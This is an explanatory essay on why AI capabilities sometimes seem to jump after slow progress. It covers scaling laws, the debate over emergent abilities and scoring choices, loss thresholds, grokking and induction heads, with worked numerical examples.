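# Sudden jumps in AI capability after slow progress, and why they are hard to anticipate

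## What is meant by a sudden jump

A sudden jump in AI capability is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend over the same period. A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, such as fixing a software bug without help. A surprising gain does not count as a jump if there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

In a typical sudden jump, people try AI on some job for years, get poor results and stop trying. Then, within weeks, many of them report that it works. Some conclude that the newest model contains something new. Others look back and find that the ability had been improving steadily, or that a two-year-old model could already do the job if asked in the right way. Telling these cases apart takes a little knowledge of how developers build models and how researchers test them.

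### Training, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers make one in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the first, pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet behave like an assistant.

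Researchers score a base model by its pretraining loss, the average error it makes when predicting text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. The error on each fragment of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was one quarter, the loss is about 1.39. Some laboratories report the same quantity as perplexity, which converts the loss into a number of equally likely options, two in the first case and four in the second. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats this number as central to the field and argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

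A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as computation, data or model size grows. A common form is L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the computation spent on training, E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants estimated from models already trained. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent. This regularity makes loss a good forecasting tool, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends it for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the formula does not specify which abilities appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) includes a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would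 appear at which loss.

In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them use more computation per question to give better answers. Finally, a developer may add a harness (also called scaffolding), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. Kaplan points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and it does not depend on the harness either.

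Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some models have trained on the test questions, which inflates their scores. Bengio and colleagues also describe a wider "evaluation gap" between test results and practical usefulness. For example, a model that scores 90 percent on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application.

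### Measuring a jump

The clearest method for measuring a jump comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group, collected about ninety suggested cases of abrupt progress and investigated some of them. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain since the last measurement by the earlier yearly rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. The group calls jumps of at least ten years substantial and those of at least a hundred years large.

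Because AI Impacts subtracts the progress expected over the elapsed time, it counts no jump when a measure stays flat for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress at once. Similarly, three years of ordinary progress in AI may look startling only because nobody had run the test during that time.

Identifying a sudden jump also requires judgement about which measure to use, whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, when it began, and whether a new point clearly departs from an established trend or merely sits off a noisy one. Measures that start from zero are a particular problem, because dividing by a rate of zero makes any progress infinite. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter, where the first one ever made counts as infinitely many years of progress. The group sets such cases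 aside, but this is harder to do in AI, because scores on a difficult benchmark can stay at zero for years and the first successes are what people want to know about.

The ten-year threshold does not carry over well to AI either, because the records can be too short. OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss, for example, goes back only to 2022. It makes more sense to set no fixed minimum size for AI and to require anyone who reports a jump to name the measure and the trend.

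A hypothetical example shows how much those two choices matter. Suppose a model attempts 100-step tasks in which any error ruins the result, and its chance of an error at each step halves every year.

| Year | Chance of a slip at each step | Jobs finished without a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 1% | 36.6% |

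Measured by slips, progress is steady, and the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Measured by finished jobs, progress is nearly flat for four years and then steep. The share of finished jobs rose by about 0.56 percentage points a year from year 1 to year 4, and by 11.6 points in year 5. At the earlier rate, that last rise would have taken about 21 years, so year 5 counts as a jump of about 20 years. But this calculation assumes a straight-line trend. Finished jobs multiplied by about 70 between years 3 and 4 and by only about 8 between years 4 and 5, so someone who expected exponential growth at the latest rate would call year 5 a slowdown. These descriptions all fit the same model and differ only in the measure used and the trend assumed. Much of the dispute over "emergent abilities", which appear in larger models but could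 not be predicted from smaller ones, is about such choices.

Pretraining loss and capability scores also diverge in real models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference. The loss also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so anyone tracking only the loss would have reported stagnation. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

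Then the loss itself began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so a year at the new pace would match about seven years at the old one. The sample of unseen text behind the figures is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it.

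An acceleration can also appear on some measures but not on another over the same months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

### Three dates for one ability

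People also disagree about when an ability arrived, often because they have different dates in mind. The earliest is when somebody could first have drawn the ability out of an existing model through prompting, light training, tools or more computation per answer, which researchers call elicitation. A later date is when the ability became reliable enough that delegating the job took less effort than doing it oneself. The date when people widely recognised that the ability mattered is usually later still.

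AI systems can take a long time to go from succeeding at a task occasionally to succeeding reliably. Bengio and colleagues report that in software engineering, the best systems of late 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The length of task at the 80 percent level had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the success rate on two-hour tasks would take roughly another 16 months to rise from 50 to 80 percent.

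People can also be slow to recognize a jump. GPT-3 was the model that first made many researchers take large language models seriously. Yet Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, it met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" and was generally considered a disappointment.

In an invented example of the three dates, the task is to reconcile a small firm's bank statements with its ledger, which takes a bookkeeper two hours. In January of year 1, a developer releases a model that gets this right 30 percent of the time when someone gives it a spreadsheet tool and one worked example. Nobody thinks to do this until the autumn, but the first date is still January because the model already had the ability then. Most bookkeepers paste their statements into a chat window, get nonsense and give up.

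The success rate of later models rises by 16 percentage points a year. Checking a model's work takes 90 minutes, and when it is wrong the bookkeeper has to redo the job by hand, which takes 120 minutes. Delegating therefore takes an average of 90 minutes plus 120 minutes times the failure rate, which is less than doing the job by hand once the success rate passes 75 percent. The rate reaches 78 percent in January of year 4, which is the second date, and hardly anyone notices. In September of year 5, a large accounting firm announces that its staff no longer reconcile accounts by hand. Within weeks the trade press covers little else, and half the profession is trying it. The recognition lag, the time from usable to widely recognised, is 20 months.

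The success rate rose steadily by 16 points a year, but the number of people using the ability jumped. An observer who reads only the trade press sees no progress for four and a half years and then a working ability, and will probably credit whichever model was newest that September. The jump in use may matter more to someone deciding whether to train as a bookkeeper, but it is a mistake to read it as a jump in the models. This mistake is hard to correct because researchers can often establish when a model first had the ability only in retrospect, by testing an old model with methods that nobody had tried when it was new.

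### Two senses of "overhang"

People in the field often call the gap between what is possible and what is happening an overhang, and they use the word in two senses. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Andy Jones (July 2020) asked in *Are we in an AI overhang* whether the world already had the means to build far more powerful systems. GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train, a trivial sum for the largest technology companies. Jones expected it to trigger projects a hundred times larger at firms such as Google and Facebook within months. The under-used resources were computing power and the money to buy it.

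The projects did not come that quickly. Nine months later Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and accepted that reality had fallen well short of those fears. Jones still believed that an overhang of orders of magnitude existed, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder than expected. Even someone who correctly identifies an overhang may therefore be unable to predict when it will end.

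Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used "capability overhang" in a second sense in March 2023. In a remark that Willison (2023) reproduces, Clark wrote that GPT-4 had such an overhang because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities or possible misuses when it was released, and that people would find out together over the coming years. Here the powerful system already exists, and the overhang is the gap between what it could do if well used and what people use it for.

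A computing overhang closes when somebody trains a larger model, which shows up in budgets and usually in the pretraining loss. A capability overhang can close without new training, as users find better prompts, tools and working habits, so budgets and loss may not change. Writers mix the two senses of "overhang". For example, *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a post about the coding agents of late 2025, takes its title from Jones's question but describes gains that depend on the user's skill. Once either gap starts to close, use can spread fast because running a model costs far less than training it, by a factor of millions according to one reply to Jones.

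### Candidate explanations

Six mechanisms can produce an apparent jump. A pass/fail score can hide partial progress until the model gets the last step right. A model can learn something abruptly during training. Developers or users can discover late how to draw out an ability the model already had. Steady gains in reliability can reach the point where delegating tasks becomes worthwhile. Progress can actually speed up, as OpenAI's loss figures suggest it did in early 2026. And people can be slow to notice progress or to act on it.

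These can act together and hide one another. The bookkeepers' surprise came from a late discovery about tools, a reliability threshold at 75 percent and 20 months of inattention, even though the trend did not break. A real break in year 3 would have made the second date earlier, but a reader of the trade press could not have told the difference.

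## Scores that turn smooth improvement into a jump

The dispute over emergent abilities concerns charts of test scores against model size. On some tests, small models and models ten times larger both score no better than chance, while even larger models score far above it. Researchers disagree about whether the models change abruptly or only their scores do. If only the scores do, a better scoring method might reveal progress early enough to warn people of the next jump.

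### Abilities that appeared with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects examples from published tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several Google and DeepMind models. It measures size by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and by the computation used in training. In the basic set-up, researchers put a few worked examples before each question and gave the model no further training.

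"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots models' scores against the computation used to train them. On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising sharply at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 percent, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

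Such a chart can mislead experts, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's failure was due to its size.

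Wei and colleagues did not treat these sizes as fixed requirements. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data may explain the difference.

These results and the models that produced them are now out of date. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, itself long superseded, scored 96.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that researchers once thought beyond language models. The charts still matter because scores on tests at the edge of current ability can follow the same curve.

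### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Wei and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this into a mathematical argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

Suppose that a model's loss on each symbol of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows, following a scaling law. The probability p of getting that symbol right, which equals e^(−loss), then rises smoothly. Now suppose that an answer needs L right symbols (L here is a length, not a loss) and that mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then about p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of 20 symbols, this gives:

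| Chance that each symbol is right | Loss per symbol | Expected wrong symbols out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 4 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.2 | 82% |

The loss shrinks by a factor of four to five from row to row, roughly as a scaling law predicts when model size is multiplied by the same amount each time. But the exact-match score starts near zero and then rises sharply, like the share of finished jobs in the earlier 100-step example. Because p^L equals e^(−L × loss), the score stays near zero until the loss gets close to 1/L. It reaches 37 percent when the loss equals 1/L, which is 0.2 for a five-symbol answer and 0.05 for a 20-symbol answer. The same steadily improving model therefore seems to learn short sums before long ones.

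Small tests exaggerate the jump. A model that gets each symbol right 70 percent of the time would produce a perfect 20-symbol answer about once in 1,250 attempts. On a test of 100 such questions it would probably score zero, as if it had no ability. Gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the jump, because a steep but continuous climb looks like a leap if nobody has tested models of intermediate size.

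The choice of score can make the same results look like an acceleration or a slowdown. In published figures for three-digit addition, quoted by Berti and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. If every answer had three digits and mistakes were independent, the success rates per digit would be the cube roots of these scores, or 22, 43 and 93 percent. For each tenfold increase in size, the gain in whole-answer accuracy rose from 21 percentage points between the first two models to 64 between the last two, while the gain in per-digit accuracy fell from 64 points to 44. This calculation assumes that whole-answer scores depend on per-digit accuracy in this way, so it cannot serve as evidence that they do.

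### Testing the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored only whole answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of symbols that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, and the models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on whole answers. Whole-answer accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L, the pattern expected if a model gets each of the L symbols right independently with probability p.

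"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published BIG-Bench results because most models with reported emergent abilities could not be queried. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable score. In a list of emergent abilities that a researcher had labelled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Some reported jumps may also be due to chance, since BIG-Bench offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, score and model family, and a few are bound to look abrupt.

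"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes how researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a series correctly.

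These experiments show that scoring alone can produce a jump, and that it probably did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. Other jumps may have different causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Berti and colleagues are more critical. They note that if a model answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724, token edit distance counts one small mistake although the result is off by 7,000. They also object to plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which can make a rise from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gradual. Both objections are fair, but their complaint that the paper used too strict a threshold for spotting jumps matters less, because the 92 percent figure comes from the hand-labelled list and does not depend on that threshold.

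They also list tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including translation from French to English. But the usual translation score, BLEU, gives credit for matching runs of several words, and simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that it can change sharply when the error rate per symbol changes only slightly. Partial credit therefore does not guarantee a smooth score, so at least the translation example is weak.

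### Whole answers and advance forecasts

Many users need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. At 95 percent accuracy per symbol, a model gets a high partial-credit score, but someone who needs 20 right symbols gets a usable answer only about one time in three. For that person, the rise from 1 to 82 percent is a real jump in usefulness, even though the model improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score may depend on what people want, and they knew of no study on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

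The argument is also less useful for forecasting a jump than for explaining one afterward. A forecaster has to choose the smoother score in advance, measure it on small models and extrapolate it. Converting the extrapolated score into a share of fully correct answers then magnifies any forecasting error. If a forecaster expects 95 percent accuracy per symbol and the next model reaches 93 or 97 percent, the share of perfect 20-symbol answers will be 23 or 54 percent instead of 36. The model's mistakes may also cluster in the same answers, in which case p^L is the wrong formula.

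Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps. They found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Researchers have since developed forecasting methods meant to make better use of such hidden progress.

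### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

The p^L argument applies to answers with many symbols, but many of the reported jumps came from multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step to explain why such scores are hard to predict.

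The calculation converts the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option into an ordinary probability. It then discards everything the model might have written other than the listed options, and rescales the probabilities of those options to add up to one. The model gets the point if the correct option has the highest probability. Suppose a question has four options and the correct one gets 40 percent. The model is right if the other three get 20 percent each, but wrong if one of them gets all of the remaining 60 percent. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

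The team tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and measured, question by question, how closely performance tracked training computation. On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90 percent of the questions. After the rescaling step, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered the share further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

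The Brier score did not restore predictability, although it had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper. A curve can therefore be smooth and still be hard to predict. Averaging over many questions does not help either, because shifts in probability among the wrong options do not cancel out. In principle, forecasters could predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The team found that these probabilities tend to rise along with that of the correct option, but they vary by several orders of magnitude, and it is unclear whether anyone can extrapolate them accurately.

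### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Another group of researchers accepts that the jumps are real but thinks model size is the wrong variable to plot them against. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same pretraining loss as a larger model trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training.

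When the team plotted scores against loss, the scores for all three model sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. At a loss of 2.2, a model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. The team also trained 28 smaller models on less text, and these stayed near chance on the same four tests.

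This helps explain why the model size at which an ability appears keeps changing. Better data or longer training lets a smaller model reach the required loss. Du and colleagues cite a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation.

A loss threshold can be converted into a model size, but a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the scaling law gives the loss as floor + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is another fitted constant. A model then reaches a threshold η when N = N₀ × (η − floor)^(−1/α). Suppose α is 0.1, the floor is 1.7 and the forecaster puts the threshold at 2.2. If the true threshold is 2.15, the model has to be nearly three times as large as predicted.

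Du and colleagues also challenge the idea that smoother scores make the jumps disappear. On MMLU and the Chinese exam, the probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this is misleading. On four-option questions whose answers are evenly spread, a model that always chooses A with complete certainty averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither does better than chance, so the difference in score reflects only the first model's overconfidence.

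They make a similar point about the loss on correct answers. During training, wrong answers often become more probable along with the right ones, because the model is getting better at producing text that looks like an answer. The ability the test is meant to measure appears only when the probabilities of right and wrong answers separate. The two camps therefore disagree partly about what counts as progress, because the smoothest measures are often the least closely tied to the ability being tested.

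Further evidence from a controlled setting supports the idea that abilities appear when loss falls to a certain level. In the small-model experiment in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models acquired certain abilities after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes acquired them at about the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models trained on the same data had equal abilities when their losses were equal, even if their designs differed.

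The condition about data seriously restricts the threshold's use. A loss of 2.2 on one collection of text does not mean the same as 2.2 on another, so outsiders cannot apply the threshold to a new company's model. Berti and colleagues describe two models that had the same loss but very different abilities after the type of text changed. Thresholds in pretraining loss also leave out everything that happens after pretraining, which was enough to account for the difference in ability between GPT-4o and o3.

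Learning can also depend on a threshold in the mixture of training data. In an experiment that Berti and colleagues summarise, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. If the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. The change remained sharp when the researchers measured it by loss, a continuous score.

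### Luck in a single training run

Most charts of emergent abilities show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of each size many times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

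At many sizes, models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds fell into two clusters, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. The proportion of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size would see a jump at whatever size a run first happened to succeed. Depending on the seed, performance rose abruptly or smoothly with size. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

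The team found a similar split on MMLU. They took a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset some of its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the scores formed two clusters. One was near zero because those models failed to give a valid answer, and the other was at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored at about chance or better every time. Much of the split comes from whether a model learned the answer format, which is a smaller achievement than learning a subject such as law or history.

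Nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times, so we don't know how much luck matters at that scale. But if the result holds there, forecasters should estimate the probability that a model of a given size will have an ability, rather than look for the exact size at which the ability appears.

### The disagreement in 2026

Few researchers now defend either extreme. Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Lourie and colleagues write that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity without eliminating it, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that predicting test scores remains difficult even with carefully constructed measures.

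The best evidence for gradual progress comes from comparing large numbers of models. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang analysed two collections of public test results, one covering 1,186 models and the other 4,569. They found no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve benchmarks. However, the models came from many developers and were trained on different data. If each family jumped at a different size, pooling the results would make the improvement look gradual. The study is therefore better evidence about the field as a whole than about any one series of models.

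Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that neither a smooth nor an abrupt curve can establish emergence, and the survey adopts their argument. They say researchers would have to look inside the model and find a simpler mechanism that explains the new behaviour. Researchers have begun to do this for a handful of abilities, but they have not examined most of the 137 on the best-known list.

Sudden jumps are only one reason test scores are hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. Some of the other 28 improved suddenly, while others got worse, fluctuated or had no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up, so a trend found in one laboratory may not hold in another. For example, scores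 on a test of common sense rose and fell in one team's models but followed a clean trend in another's.

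## Abrupt learning during training

The emergence charts compare finished models of different sizes, but an ability can also appear abruptly while a single model trains. A model trains in many small steps, and developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. When researchers test the checkpoints in order, they sometimes find that an ability is absent for most of the run and then appears within a short time. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate such a change, as it can between model sizes, so the most informative studies also examine the model's internal workings.

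### Grokking

In the most extreme example, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small model on division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. They gave the model half of the division table and kept the other half for testing. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols showed that 5 comes after 4, and the model had to work out any structure from the equations.

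Within 1,000 steps the model got nearly all the training equations right, but it had only memorised them and did no better than chance on the other half of the table. Its score on that half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect only near a million. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that this model could not learn division.

The team named this late generalisation "grokking". It is most pronounced when data are scarce, and with larger training sets the two scores rose closer together. On a related task, removing another 1 percent of the data when the model had 25 to 30 percent of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. The team also chose settings that made the delay easy to see, leaving weight decay out of the million-step run. This common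 technique steadily shrinks a model's connections, and it greatly helped generalisation in their other tests.

Some operations never produced a jump. The model failed to learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the allotted training, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. Its test score looked just like the flat stretch before a jump.

### The solution forms before the score moves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks was computing. They trained it repeatedly on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums in addition modulo 113. The trained network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, and going past a full circle corresponds to wrapping around at 113. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a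 + b − c)/113), which is at its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single k, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds up the cosines for five values of k. Only the correct answer scores highly on all five.

To check this account, the team deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting the component for any of the five values made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except those five components improved it. The team then tested earlier checkpoints, measuring how well the network did with only those components and how badly it did on the training sums without them. Together, the two measurements showed how far the network had moved from memorised answers to the rotation method.

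| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually takes over | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay clears away the memorised answers | Suddenly near perfect |

The model developed most of the solution while its test score was flat. The team could see this only because they already knew the finished solution, and they could not predict when the score would jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers still typically derive measures of this hidden progress from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

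Grokking also depends heavily on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of model sizes that consistently grokked narrowed as the arithmetic table grew. At the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in every one of the ten runs.

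Hidden progress can also occur without memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that were trained on their data only once and at first did badly on both training and test examples. They gradually developed useful internal features before suddenly mastering the task. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that small models' attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier fragments of the input to use, improved gradually before a sudden drop in loss. These experiments are closer to the pretraining of language models, which are trained on most of their text about once.

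### Induction heads

Language models change abruptly early in pretraining. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this change to a circuit of two attention heads. Suppose a story mentions "Marisol Quint" and later uses the name "Marisol" again. The first head has already labeled each word with the one before it, so "Quint" is labeled "came after Marisol". The second head, called the induction head, uses that label to locate "Quint" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. This works even for names that weren't in the training data, because the rule doesn't depend on the particular words.

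To gauge how well models used earlier text, the team measured how much lower their loss, or prediction error, was on the 500th fragment of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion fragments. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there for the rest of training. This means that the probability a model gave to the correct fragment was typically less than 16 percent higher at the 500th position than at the 50th before the jump, and about 49 percent higher after it. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was 1 or 2 percent of the training run.

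The training loss also briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. This is unusual because the loss averages over so many predictions that even learning arithmetic would barely change it.

For small models, there is strong evidence that induction heads cause the improvement. Single-layer models cannot normally form the circuit, and they never improved much. When the team altered the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models improved substantially. Deleting the induction heads from small models built only from attention layers removed almost all of the ability. For large models, the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as the ability improves, sometimes observed across just 15 checkpoints. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from a second, correlated kind of head, which makes this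 timing weaker evidence about either kind.

Part of the circuit also appears early in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which tries to forecast the jump in individual runs, found that the head that records the previous word was already at about ten times its starting strength while the ability to copy a repeated sequence was still close to zero, and that the models could copy one checkpoint later.

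### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Apart from the bump, pretraining loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain how loss could fall smoothly even if models learn everything in jumps. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or "quanta", each of which a model either has or lacks. They also suppose that models learn the most useful pieces first, and that how often each piece is needed to predict text follows a power law.

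Suppose, for example, that every prediction needs exactly one skill, and that its loss is 1 before the model learns that skill and 0 afterwards. The share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k², and the model learns a skill after training on 1,000 examples of it.

| Skill | Share of predictions that need it | Predictions seen before the model learns it | Average loss afterwards |
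|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 1,600 | 0.39 |
| 10th | 0.61% | 160,000 | 0.058 |
| 100th | 0.0061% | 16 million | 0.0060 |
| 1,000th | 0.000061% | 1.6 billion | 0.00061 |

From the 10th skill on, each hundredfold increase in training cuts the average loss about tenfold, just as a scaling law would predict. Learning the 100th skill lowers the average by only 1 percent, which nobody would notice on the curve. But on a test made up entirely of problems that need that skill, the loss drops from 1 to 0 at once. (The exponent of 2 keeps the arithmetic simple. Michaud and colleagues' measurements on language models imply about 1.08, so rare skills matter far more in real text.)

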